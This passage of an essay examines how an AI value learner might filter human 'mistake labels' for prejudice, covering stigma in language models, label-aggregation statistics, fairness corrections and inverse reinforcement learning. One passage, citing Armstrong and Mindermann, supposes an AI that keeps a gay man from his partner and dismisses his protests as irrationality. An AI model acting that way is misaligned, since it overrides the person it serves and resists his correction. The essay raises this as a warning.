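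In another study from that year, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) gave models vignettes about people with various conditions and asked questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. The models' answers showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. If stigma affects models' ratings of dysfunction the way a bad character affected people's ratings, the mistake labels on drinkers would pass the filter too easily. Neither study tested this, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so a designer would need to test the model she planned to use.

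The experimenter could run such a test cheaply by giving a model the evil and ordinary versions of Alex's vignette thousands of times and comparing the ratings. This would also show whether describing the mechanism helps. She could test the labels in the same way by changing only the detail that attracts disapproval, so that a man's male partner becomes a woman or a runaway slave becomes a sailor escaping from pirates. If the rating of dysfunction changes, she has found a bias that might be disapproval.

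With human testers, she could hide the detail, as Evelyn Hooker did with her experts. This works for Alex because his character is irrelevant to his symptoms. It is much harder when people disapprove of the labelled choice itself, because a tester can't judge whether a dysfunction caused the man's escape without knowing that he escaped.

Changing a detail is also a difficult test to use, because someone must decide whether the two versions deserve the same rating. Most people today would agree that the slave and the sailor deserve the same rating, but Cartwright would have said that their ratings should differ.

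## What data would the filter need, and what could the data not settle?

To compare a runaway slave with an escaping sailor, a tester needs to know who called each escape a mistake and why, what each man expected to happen, and what he did once he was free. Researchers could collect much of this information for choices people make today. A designer could then measure how far mistake labels depend on the conduct they describe, but she would still have to decide which differences are unjustified.

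### What to record with each label

| Data | What it helps to identify | Does it exist at scale? | Privacy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the label, and why | Judges who copy each other or have a stake in the verdict | Judges' identities sometimes, their reasons rarely | Exposes the judges' opinions |
| The judge's attitude to the conduct | Labels that follow dislike | Hardly at all | Reveals religious, political and sexual attitudes |
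| The person's beliefs and later view of the choice | False beliefs, as opposed to unusual values | In private messages and therapy notes | Severe |
| Behaviour when circumstances change | Conduct that is a response to surroundings | Yes, in phone, payment and medical records | Severe, because it means tracking people for years |
| Evidence of mechanism | A failure that explains the choice | Only for a few conditions, such as dementia | Medical confidentiality |
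| Labels from societies with different norms | Verdicts that depend on local norms | Opinion surveys do, but rarely about particular choices | Dangerous where the conduct is illegal |

Developers often discard the record of who gave each answer, though it is the easiest information to keep. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a dataset built from 100 people's answers to each question. The dataset includes only the totals, so nobody can check whether the same people dissent every time. Most datasets have just three to five judges per item, but Kohli's models needed between 20 and 50 to learn which items people disagree about. The task in that study was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and mistake labels may need a different number of judges.

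Storing only the majority's verdict discards dissenting labels that may be correct. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three annotators marked Arabic comments as sexist or not. The researchers found 19 comments that the majority had marked as not sexist even though they made derogatory generalisations about women. In 14 of those cases, one annotator had marked the comment as sexist.

A judge's reasons matter because the person being judged may see the same conduct differently. Muslim clients interviewed for *Therapy without faith* described therapists who treated their religion as a symptom. One therapist kept asking whether Islam was getting in the way of recovery, although the religion gave the client a peace that nothing else did. A value learner trained only on the therapist's notes might treat the client's prayer as a mistake. The client's account would correct this, but a person's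 later view also needs checking, because regret can come from shame.

Labels from several societies help because their prejudices differ. If judges in a country that bans alcohol and judges in a wine-growing region both call the drinker's evening a mistake, local dislike of alcohol is less likely to be the reason. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) similarly proves that a majority vote of classifiers goes wrong only where at least half of them share an error, so differing biases do little harm. But in 1950, judges in most countries would have shared the error about gay men.

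Some definitions also depend on local norms. As Live Science's *Is belief in God a delusion?* points out, the American Psychiatric Association's definition of a delusion makes an exception for beliefs that a person's culture shares. The founder of a religion might therefore count as deluded until they gained followers. Two judges in different societies could apply this definition correctly and give the same belief opposite labels.

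The most useful records are also the most dangerous to keep. European data protection law specially protects information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. These categories cover most of what a filter would need for contested conduct. In a country that imprisons gay men, police could use a database of men's partners and their neighbours' opinions of them to decide whom to arrest. A designer can avoid much of this danger by asking judges about invented people.

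### Matched cases

Suppose a researcher invents a 35-year-old man named Tom, who spends a fifth of his income on one activity, sleeps five hours a night because of it, and has ignored his doctor's warning about his blood pressure. Tom says the activity is worth it. The researcher writes four versions of the story, in which the activity is mountaineering, prayer, computer gaming, or a relationship with a man whom Tom's family refuses to meet. The researcher then assigns 400 judges at random to each version and asks them whether Tom is making a mistake.

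As in the experiments on disorder judgements, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the one detail that varies, here the activity. Let r be the share of judges who call Tom's choice a mistake, and r<sub>0</sub> the share who would do so if nobody disapproved of the activity. If disapproval never stops a judge from giving a label, then

share of the labels that are disapproval labels = (r − r<sub>0</sub>) / r.

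The researcher can observe r but not r<sub>0</sub>. If she thinks the four cases are alike and that hardly anyone disapproves of mountaineering, she can use the mountaineer's rate as r<sub>0</sub> for all of them, as in the table, which uses hypothetical answers.

| Tom's activity | Judges who call it a mistake | Share of those labels that come from disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Mountaineering | 20% | 0% |
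| Prayer | 25% | 20% |
| Relationship | 50% | 60% |
| Gaming | 60% | 67% |

With 400 judges per version, chance alone could easily produce the five-point gap for prayer but not the gaps for gaming and the relationship. The experiment doesn't show which gaming labels are bad. A filter could give each gaming label a weight of one third, or the researcher could show every judge all four versions and look for people who condemn the gamer and excuse the mountaineer. But judges who see the cases side by side may adjust their answers to look consistent.

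In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, the psychologists Satchell, Fido and colleagues did something similar with questionnaires. They took items from scales that measure social media addiction and reworded them to ask about spending time with friends. They gave the new questionnaire to 807 people and scored it by the usual rule, which counts someone as addicted if they answer "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half of the items. By that rule, 69% counted as addicted to their friends. Under a stricter rule, which required such an answer to every item, five people (0.62%) did.

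The study was a satire, and part of its result comes from a rule that counts a neutral answer as a symptom. It still exposes a fault in the scales, because a questionnaire that classifies most people as addicted to their friends cannot be good evidence that heavy users of social media are ill. Some people may still be addicted to social media, since an app might hold their attention in ways that friends do not.

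Researchers have already tested language models on matched cases. The study that found extra mental health referrals for gay, bisexual and transgender emergency patients paired each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected over 1.7 million recommendations from the models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports smaller differences between patient groups when ten models judged patients with bowel complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.5 times as high for a Black transgender woman as for the control group, which would turn a 40% chance into 50%. They were 1.63 times as high for a Black homeless patient. Some doctors would call the higher odds for the homeless patient reasonable, because homelessness puts people under great strain.

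Tom's four cases raise the same difficulty, because the judges' answers are compatible with different estimates of how much disapproval contributes to the gaming labels. Companies design games to keep people playing, so perhaps a gamer who says it is worth it is less believable than a mountaineer who says the same. If 45% of judges with nothing against gaming would still call Tom's gaming a mistake, disapproval accounts for only a quarter of the gaming labels, since (60 − 45)/60 is 25%. Or perhaps people admire mountaineers too much, and 40% of judges would call the climbing a mistake if they didn't. With r<sub>0</sub> at 40%, disapproval accounts for a third of the gaming labels, and the mountaineer gets too few mistake labels.

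Prayer is even harder to match. Although the sacrifices are equal in money, sleep and health, a believer would say that the description leaves out the main benefit, while an atheist would say that Tom is giving up his sleep for a false belief.

More data can settle some of these objections. Researchers could find out how many gamers and mountaineers try to stop and fail, and then state in every version that Tom has stopped for a month without difficulty. But someone still has to decide that failed attempts to stop are relevant and that the family's embarrassment is not. Armstrong gives an example in *Normative assumptions*. If people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone calls it a bias. If they offer more because the seller complimented them, opinions are less clear, and if the whole exchange will be broadcast, paying more seems perfectly rational.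 Their behaviour changes in the same way each time. Armstrong concludes that rationality is mainly "a theory about what doesn't matter", and a designer needs such a theory before she can match two cases.

### What agreement between judges can show

Perhaps a designer could skip the matching and find the unreliable judges from the labels alone. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this, using five anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. Nobody knew the right answers, so Dawid and Skene estimated each doctor's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the doctors' answers.

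The method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out for labels from language models. It first uses a guess at each judge's reliability to calculate how likely each choice is to be a mistake:

p(y<sub>i</sub> = k) ∝ π<sub>k</sub> × ∏<sub>m</sub> θ<sub>m</sub>(z<sub>im</sub> | k).

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the true verdict on choice i, and k is either "mistake" or "sensible". π<sub>k</sub> is the share of all choices whose true verdict is k, z<sub>im</sub> is the label that judge m gave to choice i, and θ<sub>m</sub>(z | k) is the probability that judge m gives the label z when the true verdict is k. The product runs over all the judges. The second step uses these probabilities to improve the estimate of each judge's reliability:

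θ<sub>m</sub>(j | k) = Σ<sub>i: z<sub>im</sub> = j</sub> p(y<sub>i</sub> = k) / Σ<sub>i</sub> p(y<sub>i</sub> = k).

For example, it estimates how often Ann recognises a mistake by adding up the probabilities of "mistake" for the choices she labelled as mistakes and dividing by the same sum over all choices. It also updates π<sub>k</sub>, then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. It commonly starts from the majority vote.

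Suppose five judges label 1,000 choices. Of these, 400 are ordinary mistakes, 400 are ordinary sensible choices, and 200 are gay men's choices of partner, which are sensible by the men's own values. Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan believe that a man who chooses a male partner is making a mistake, and Eve does not. Each judge also slips independently on one choice in ten and gives the opposite of the label they believe is correct.

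| | Mistakes recognised: true rate | Mistakes recognised: estimate | Sensible choices recognised: true rate | Sensible choices recognised: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan | 90% | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| Eve | 90% | 63% | 90% | 90% |

With enough data, the method groups the gay men's choices with the ordinary mistakes, because that explains the votes best. It therefore counts the four prejudiced judges as accurate and concludes that Eve misses over a third of all mistakes. When the four call a man's choice of partner a mistake and Eve calls it sensible, the estimated odds that it was a mistake are

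(0.6/0.4) × (0.9/0.1)<sup>4</sup> × (0.37/0.9) ≈ 4,000 to 1.

Checking how well the model fits would not reveal the problem. The method assumes that judges err independently once the true verdict is fixed, and the votes fit that assumption perfectly if the "true verdict" is whatever the four judges believe. If only Ann had the prejudice, the same calculation would correctly rate her as less reliable. The method therefore helps when few judges share a prejudice but does harm when most of them do.

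Better analysis of the votes cannot fix this. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider judges whose answers depend on the truth only through a shared way of seeing the cases. They prove that the pattern of answers is then the same whether the shared view is right or wrong, so adding judges or calculating a different statistic from their answers cannot show which it is.

Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's method to two real datasets in which people had rated chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. In the more complete one, the method assigned a probability of over 99% to its verdict on 98% of the conversations. It also estimated that raters recognised a truly safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli attributes these low estimates to the method counting legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but acknowledges that the raw votes aren't objectively correct either.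 Someone who believes that each conversation really is safe or unsafe could defend the method's verdicts.

Newer methods allow for errors that judges share, but they need extra assumptions. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for several hidden factors behind judges' scores, such as an answer's quality and its length. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with earlier ways of combining judges. They usually assume that quality is the factor that accounts for the most shared variation. In labels from 1950 on gay relationships, that factor might well have been disapproval. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples, which again requires trusted raters. Armstrong sees the same problem in training a system on a database of known lies and half-truths, because people would have to label the database.

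*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) instead offers a method that allows for judges who share a source of error, as long as the data record that source. This is a good reason to ask judges what they think of the conduct. If some disapprove of gaming and others don't, a statistician can compare the labels the two groups give the same gamer. This measures the gap between the groups but doesn't show which is right, since people who dislike gaming may have seen the harm it can do, such as a relative losing a job over it.

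### Correcting labels towards a chosen standard

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning often start from the other end and assume something about what unbiased labels would look like. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness rule that the designer has chosen, and that the judges came as close to the truth as their bias allowed. They measure closeness with a standard formula for the distance between probabilities, from which it follows that

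y<sub>true</sub>(y | x) ∝ y<sub>bias</sub>(y | x) × e<sup>λc(x, y)</sup>.

The left side is the probability that an unbiased judge would give case x the label y, and y<sub>bias</sub> is the probability that the actual judges do. The function c expresses the fairness rule, and λ is the strength of the correction. In practice, the procedure keeps the labels unchanged and gives some of them more weight in training, adjusting λ until the system's predictions satisfy the rule.

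Take the rule that two groups should receive mistake labels equally often. Suppose that judges call 50% of gay men's choices of partner mistakes and 10% of straight men's, that the groups are the same size, and that the judges treat everyone within a group alike. The odds of a mistake label are then 1 for gay men and 1/9 for straight men. For groups of equal size, the formula multiplies one group's odds by some factor and divides the other's by the same factor. A factor of three makes them equal:

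1 ÷ 3 = 1/3 and 1/9 × 3 = 1/3.

Odds of 1/3 are a probability of 25%. The correction halves the rate for gay men but raises the rate for straight men from 10% to 25%, because the rule requires only that the rates match. A designer who thinks the judges were right about straight men must add that assumption, which *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) allows. Both rates would then be 10%, and at least four in five of the labels on gay men would be false.

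Equal rates of mistake labels across groups are a reasonable standard for choices of partner but a poor one for drinking. Heavy drinkers probably do make more mistakes about drinking than people who rarely drink, and a correction that equalised the rates would discount the labels that might help them. So the designer must already have a view about which groups make more mistakes.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing what affects what. The tester uses what she knows about the person to infer unobserved background factors, changes the person's group in the equations, and recalculates everything that depends on the group.

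For the depressed gay man, she would ask whether he would still have received the label if his partner had been a woman. In that case, his family might not have cut him off, and he might not have become depressed. If the model includes those effects, a prediction that relies on his depression can fail the test, even if nobody told the system that he was gay. This is an advantage over simply hiding the partner's sex. Kusner and colleagues achieved fairness in this sense with only a small loss of accuracy in their main example, which predicts law students' first-year grades.

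But someone has to supply the model, and Kusner and colleagues warn that assumptions about what would have happened are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They also take the list of protected characteristics as given. A designer in 1950 would probably have left out sexual orientation, and a designer today must decide whether to include heavy drinking or a passion for games.

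Other methods search for suspect labels instead of correcting all of them. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) starts from a system's wrong predictions and traces them back to the training labels that influenced them most. The paper tests this on handwritten digits and chest X-rays with some labels deliberately flipped, so it was already known which predictions were wrong. Someone working with psychiatric diagnoses would first need trusted judgments about some of the cases to know which predictions were wrong.

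One could instead look for labels that disagree with a model trained on the rest. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measures bias this way in the outlines that annotators draw on medical images, but warns that the method underestimates severe bias. When nearly all the outlines for a group are wrong in the same way, the model learns the same error and disagrees with few of them. For the same reason, a prejudice that every judge shares would be just as hard to detect.

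### Testing the filter on past errors

A designer could test the filter on old labels that nearly everyone now rejects, such as those given to runaway slaves, gay men and Soviet dissidents, and count how many it discards. This is worth doing because a filter that keeps Cartwright's label for runaway slaves is clearly unfit for use.

A filter could also pass by discarding every label on contested conduct, so the test needs old labels that have held up. In 1604 James I of England published an attack on smoking, calling it hateful to the nose and dangerous to the lungs. He disapproved of tobacco, but he was right about the lungs, and many smokers have since wished they had never started. A good filter should keep some labels like his.

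The test is too easy for current language models. Their training data repeatedly describes Cartwright's disease as a notorious example of bad science, so they can reject the label without applying any test of disorder. Changing the names and the setting would help a little. A stricter test would use a model trained only on texts from before 1950 and ask it about diagnoses that psychiatrists later abandoned. That would come closer to showing whether the filter could catch a prejudice found in most of its sources.

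Even then, the test would include only the prejudices that people have already recognised. Chang and Zhang analyse a similar problem, in which an expert checks only the items that a screening system passes on, so nobody knows how many good ones it missed. Their arithmetic also applies here. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of contested mistake label, and society has seriously re-examined 200 of them and rejected 120 as prejudice. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 might also be prejudices. A filter that catches all 120 could therefore be catching as few as 13% of the prejudices that exist (120 out of 920) or as many as 100%.

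Chang and Zhang's remedy is to check a random sample of the unexamined items. In their example, which has the same numbers, checking 192 of the 800 unexamined items is enough to estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. This works when an expert can recognise a good item on sight. But a panel of respected psychiatrists sampling the unexamined labels in 1950 would have approved most of the ones on gay men.

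The prejudices that society has recognised are not a random selection either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a condition under which judged cases can represent the rest, namely that the recorded facts account for why those cases came up for judgment. Psychiatrists reconsidered homosexuality partly because gay activists disrupted their meetings and argued with them in public. People with severe dementia cannot protest in this way, so a test built from past errors would probably include few prejudices about them, even though other people judge their choices every day.

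## Does the filter remove value judgements or only move them?

Even a filter that rejected every diagnosis people now recognise as prejudice would rest on value judgements. The filter moves value judgements from the individual mistake labels into its own design, where people may find them easier to agree on and correct, or harder to notice.

### Why the filter needs an outside assumption

Suppose a filter uses only behaviour, both the drinker's and his judges'. (Giving a label is an action, so the policy π can cover that too.) Its verdicts then depend only on π, and we can write them as f(π). Whenever a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do their negatives, which means that

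f(p(R)) = f(π) = f(−p(−R)).

The filter keeps the same labels whether the drinker values his health and sometimes fails to protect it, or wants to ruin his health and mostly fails at that. Both accounts predict the filter's verdicts with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

new odds = old odds × P(f(π) | p, R) / P(f(π) | −p, −R) = old odds × 1.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how often a machine can help the drinker correctly if it has seen only his behaviour. Suppose the machine helps him stop with probability 0.7 and helps him drink with probability 0.3. It is right 70% of the time if he values his health and 30% of the time if he wants to ruin it. These two figures can never add up to more than 100%, so the machine is right at most half the time under at least one account of what he values, however long it watches. In simulations by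 Biechy and colleagues, classifiers that saw up to 800 of a user's choices did no better than chance at telling a biased user from an unbiased one.

*Provenance and Authorization* adds that reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified limits on the possible accounts can solve the problem. But someone has to decide which statements are reliable and which limits are justified. Experiments have drawbacks too. Biechy and colleagues needed at least 16 staged failures in a row to expose confirmation bias, and staged failures can't reveal that a user always overlooks the same share of his wins. The researchers would also forbid faking outcomes for real users.

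Now let the filter use other evidence, e, such as testimony, a brain scan or evolutionary history. The evidence changes the odds of the health pair, on which the evening drink is a mistake, against the drink pair by

P(e | health pair) / P(e | drink pair),

but neither pair implies anything about scans or ancestors. To fill in the two probabilities, the designer must assume some link between the evidence and his values.

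| Evidence | A link that makes the drink a mistake | A link that makes it a good choice |
|---|---|---|
| He says in the morning that he wants to stop | People mean what they say the morning after | People say what their wives want to hear |
| The sight of a bottle strongly activates his striatum, a brain region involved in reward | The activity is a craving | The activity shows how much he values the drink |
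| The mechanism that makes him want another drink once helped his ancestors survive | A mechanism that now harms him has failed, so he chooses badly | What helped his ancestors has no bearing on what he values |

*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) warns against reading welfare directly from activity in the striatum, because the signals there depend on context.

Every science relies on assumptions, but scientists can usually check them. A biologist who doubts her microscope can look through another one. The designer could check whether the drinker says the same thing when his wife is away, but would then have to assume something about what he tells strangers. Some links in the table are more doubtful than others. Most people would accept that a man who repeatedly says he wants to stop drinking probably means it. The links from brains and ancestors to values are much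 more open to dispute.

### Where the value judgements go

Suppose a judge in 1950 called a gay man's choice of partner a mistake. Whether the filter keeps that label depends on how the designer sets up each of its parts.

| Part of the filter | A choice that favours keeping the label | A choice that favours discarding it |
|---|---|---|
| Account of function | Sexual attraction is for reproduction | Sexual attraction is for forming close bonds |
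| Reference class | All men of his age | Men of his age with the same orientation |
| Standard of harm | His society's | His own |
| Threshold, if the tester puts the probability of a harmful dysfunction at 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Flag for contested conduct | The matter is settled, so nobody tests the label | The matter is contested, so someone tests it |
| Choice of judges and testers | Psychiatrists who share the disapproval | Experts who don't know which men are gay |

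The filter has six parts with two options each, which makes 64 possible versions. A designer who knew which labels she wanted to keep could probably find a version that kept them and defend each option she picked as reasonable. All 64 versions also share the assumption that a choice arising from a harmful dysfunction is a mistake.

Perhaps she could avoid these choices by training a system to recognise unreliable statements. Armstrong considers this in *Normative assumptions* and objects that a database of statements labelled as lies or half-truths is "just asking humans again". If a man can mislead us by saying he isn't racist, he can also mislead us by saying he was telling the truth. If other people label his statement, their biases affect what the system learns about his. A psychiatrist who assesses a mistake label is also judging another person's judgement, even if she follows a stated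 method.

Armstrong admits that his own proposal has the same feature. He would first teach an AI to recognise the emotions and the stories about themselves that people care about, and then let it use these to interpret their answers. The AI would still learn from human labels, but he thinks people give more useful answers to some questions than to others. This is a good defence of the filter too, because a psychiatrist can probably judge more reliably whether a patient's memory is failing than whether the patient should have a boyfriend.

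He also argues that calling something a bias requires a view about what should not matter. In his pricing example, buyers may respond the same way to a random number, a compliment and a compliment that the whole world hears, yet only the first response is clearly a bias. The difference must come from what people think a buyer can reasonably care about.

Armstrong suggests that we see ourselves as having a few deep emotions, such as shame and joy, and dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions. A random number in a quiet classroom involves none of these emotions, while a broadcast puts the buyer's reputation at stake. A commenter on the essay points out that someone might enjoy being swayed by numbers and pay extra for it, as other people pay for entertainment. We can call this person biased only if we decide that people don't care about that sort of thing.

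Psychiatrists who offered to cure gay men similarly decided that a man could lose his desire for other men and remain essentially himself. A man who had built his life around his partner might have seen that desire as part of who he was.

### Pointing the learner at psychology

Armstrong has also argued that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than his behaviour does, so the rest must come from assumptions. The account "he always does what he wants" explains all of his behaviour and adds almost no information to it, but it still requires at least one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, that the behaviour doesn't contain. Even if the account were correct, the learner would need to know that it was correct and that its negative, "he always does the opposite of what he wants", was not.

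A single mistake label from a judge who is never wrong could supply that bit. A label from a judge who is right 80% of the time supplies less:

1 + 0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

A learner that put the judge's accuracy at 20% would draw the opposite conclusion from the same label.

Armstrong wants to add as few assumptions as possible. He suggests that if an AI already understood human concepts well, it might be enough to tell it to read a collection of psychology research and treat the research as roughly true. This instruction is short, but an AI that followed it would adopt every value judgement in the collection.

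Suppose someone had given this instruction in 1968, when the American Psychiatric Association published the second edition of its diagnostic manual. The manual listed homosexuality among the sexual deviations, in the same broad section as alcoholism. According to the manual, many people with such deviations found their own practices distasteful but could not replace them with normal sexual behaviour. A learner using this description would have found inability, distress and felt regret in gay men, much as it finds them in the drinker. It would have concluded that gay men wanted to stop and tried to help them do so.

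The word "roughly" allows the learner to reject some of what it reads, but it must still decide what to reject. In the wider literature of 1968, it would have found Evelyn Hooker's blind comparison of gay and heterosexual men, and a 1962 book by the psychoanalyst Irving Bieber and colleagues that treated homosexuality as pathological, based on psychoanalysts' reports about their patients. The learner would have reached Bieber's conclusion if it counted experts, but Hooker's if it followed a rule that has nothing to do with sex and gave more weight to blind ratings and to people who were not patients.

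A learner that relies on today's research would avoid the error of 1968 but might repeat errors in that research that nobody has noticed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar worry about building known biases into a model of human choice, because the list of biases can only be as good as current knowledge.

### Which assumptions are strong enough?

Researchers have since worked out what a learner can infer under various assumptions about how people choose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work in economics and computer science. By their formulas, with ten situations and three possible actions, it takes 20 numbers to describe a person's behaviour and 321 to describe the preferences, beliefs and patience behind it.

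To close the gap, researchers might assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct, or that the value of one action in each situation is known. For example, one team inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the server wants to win the game. Other researchers have shown how to recover a person's reward function, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments that work differently enough.

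These methods assume that people do what is best by their own values, apart from influences that the observer can't see, so they treat the drinker's drinking as a preference. Rawat and Rust also warn that a model with a wrong assumption about the value of an action can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the values wrong. In their trivial example, the value of each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If the drinker drinks on 80% of evenings, drinking gets ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and staying sober gets ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. This model would reproduce his behaviour exactly whatever he wanted.

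*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows for people's mistakes but assumes that the mistakes fade with experience. If an AI system knows only that a person's average shortfall in value shrinks towards zero, it can infer which action is best for him but not how much better it is. It can infer more if he settles into Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its value according to a known formula. Suppose he ends up visiting one café on 60% of days and another on 30%, and β, which measures how closely his choices follow value, is 1. The first café is then worth ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69 more to him. The assumption that mistakes fade is sensible for someone trying out cafés in a new town, but it implies that a man who has drunk every evening for 20 years values drinking most.

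Some lasting errors are also manageable. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that error-prone choices can reveal what is good for people if the errors take one particular form, in which prices affect what people notice. But *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that several well-known models of imperfect choice allow more than one explanation even when the researcher has seen a choice from every possible menu. For instance, if a man never orders the beer, he may dislike it or may never have noticed it.

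*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how people can choose inconsistently without making a mistake. A woman who must choose between her career and caring for her father may find that neither outweighs the other. If she has to choose repeatedly, she may pick her career in March and her father in May, and an AI system designed to infer a single ranking will wrongly classify her reasoning as faulty.

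Schwarzer and colleagues propose that a learner could instead study people whose rewards it already knows, but their method requires the people it later serves to behave like the people it learned from. They also cite a 2023 result that, for some kinds of decision, even a tiny error in the model of how people choose can make the inferred values almost arbitrarily wrong.

None of this work uses a disorder test, but it suggests how knowledge of a disorder could help. Suppose a doctor establishes that a woman with failing memory forgets three in ten of the bills she has paid. A learner that accounts for this error can disregard her double payments and infer her values from everything else she buys. It has to assume that she doesn't enjoy paying bills twice, which hardly anyone would dispute. Nobody can yet specify an error this precisely for the drinker, or be sure that there is one.

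### Is it progress to move a value judgement?

With a filter, a designer who has labels on 1,000 kinds of contested conduct makes six main choices and applies them to every label, instead of deciding how far to trust the judges on each kind. But the number of assumptions is a poor measure of progress, because even a single assumption, such as "people always choose well", can be a bad one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) likewise finds no evident reason for a preference for simple theories to guide policy decisions.

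A better argument for the filter is that a general rule can commit people to verdicts they did not expect. Cartwright would have had to say that sailors who escaped from pirates were ill too, or explain the difference. Someone who wants to keep the mistake labels on gamers must explain why the rule does not apply to mountaineers. General rules are also easier to agree on. People who disagree about homosexuality may still agree that memory loss is a dysfunction, or that testers should not know a patient's orientation when it is irrelevant to the question. And when people find a fault in a rule, they can correct every label it affected at once.

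On the other hand, a value judgement is harder to challenge when it looks like biology. A neighbour in 1950 who called homosexuality a sin was openly expressing a moral view that anyone could reject. A psychiatrist who called it a failure of sexual development seemed to be reporting a fact, which few patients had the training to dispute. The diagnosis also discredited the people best placed to object. When the gay psychiatrist John Fryer spoke at the American Psychiatric Association's 1972 meeting, he wore a mask and used a false name to protect his career.

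An AI system might make such objections even less effective. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone who was irrational. If a filter keeps the 1950 label and the system infers that the gay man really values celibacy, it would score his evenings with his partner at 0.2 and could raise the score to 0.8 by keeping the two men apart. His protests would not stop it, because it would count them as part of his irrationality.

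Biological language protected the diagnosis, but it also gave Hooker a claim to test. No personality test could have refuted the neighbour who called homosexuality a sin. A medical claim is hardest to challenge when it predicts nothing, as with the Soviet theory of slow schizophrenia. A designer could therefore require every claim of dysfunction in the filter to come with an observation that would count against it.

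Several checks could show whether a particular filter had improved matters:

- **Vary the design.** The designer runs all 64 versions on the same labels. If nearly all of them agree about memory loss but split evenly over sex and drink, her design choices are deciding the contested cases.
- **Write the rules first.** A religious panel and a secular panel judge a set of contested labels directly. Each then writes rules for a new set of labels before seeing them. If the panels agree on 55% of labels when judging directly and their rules agree on 80%, the move has reduced the disagreement. If the figure stays at 55%, they have built the disagreement into the rules.
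- **Plant a flaw.** Two groups of reviewers examine a filter that counts gay men as dysfunctional by comparing them only with heterosexual men. One group reads that the designer thinks heterosexual relationships are better, and the other reads that male attraction typically serves reproduction. If 80% of the first group object and only 30% of the second do, the biological wording is hiding the value judgement.

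The figures are hypothetical, and if both panels shared a prejudice, comparing them would not reveal it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate the standards it follows. The negotiation would help most if it included the people whose choices others call disordered, but in 1950 few gay men could have taken part openly without risking their jobs or arrest.

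### Asking people themselves

A designer could also ask people, after they have had time to think, whether they made a mistake. Economists have a similar standard, which *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* describes as the preferences people would endorse under better conditions, free of errors and failures of self-control.

| Case | The person's considered judgement | The filter |
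|---|---|---|
| A traveller misreads a timetable | Mistake | Discards the label if it tests it |
| A slave runs away | Good choice | Depends on what the tester believes about slaves |
| The drinker has another drink | Mistake, on many mornings | Depends on how the tester describes the mechanism's function |
| A gay man who grew up ashamed meets his partner | Possibly a mistake | Depends on the reference class and the standard of harm |
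| A patient with severe anorexia refuses food | Possibly a good choice | Probably keeps the mistake label |
| A woman with failing memory pays a bill twice | Mistake, if someone shows her both receipts | Keeps the label |

In the first three cases, the person's own judgement is at least as good a guide as the filter. Using it assumes that people usually know whether they got what they wanted, which is fairly uncontroversial. People can also identify mistakes that involve no disorder. Armstrong has suggested asking them whether a given factor ought to influence their decisions. Many people who show a racial bias say that race shouldn't, and the shopper swayed by an irrelevant number would probably say the same about the number.

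This approach has its own hidden choices, because someone must decide which conditions count as better. The drinker should presumably be sober and the slave out of his owner's hearing, but it is less clear how long they should think, or who should put the arguments to them. When preferences conflict, Armstrong suggests explaining the conflict to the person and seeing how they resolve it. Their answer is probably their real view if it stays the same however the question is phrased, but if it changes with the order of the arguments, the learner should treat the preference as weak.

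The ashamed man and the patient with anorexia may each give the same misleading answer every time. The filter has an advantage with the patient, because a tester may have evidence that her illness affects the judgement she is giving. The designer could also ask her again after treatment, when she may be glad that someone fed her. The designer would then have two considered judgements to choose between, and the evidence of dysfunction would be a reason to trust the later one. But some gay men also told their doctors after treatment that they were glad to be cured, and a designer who believed the diagnosis would have trusted their later answers for the same reason.
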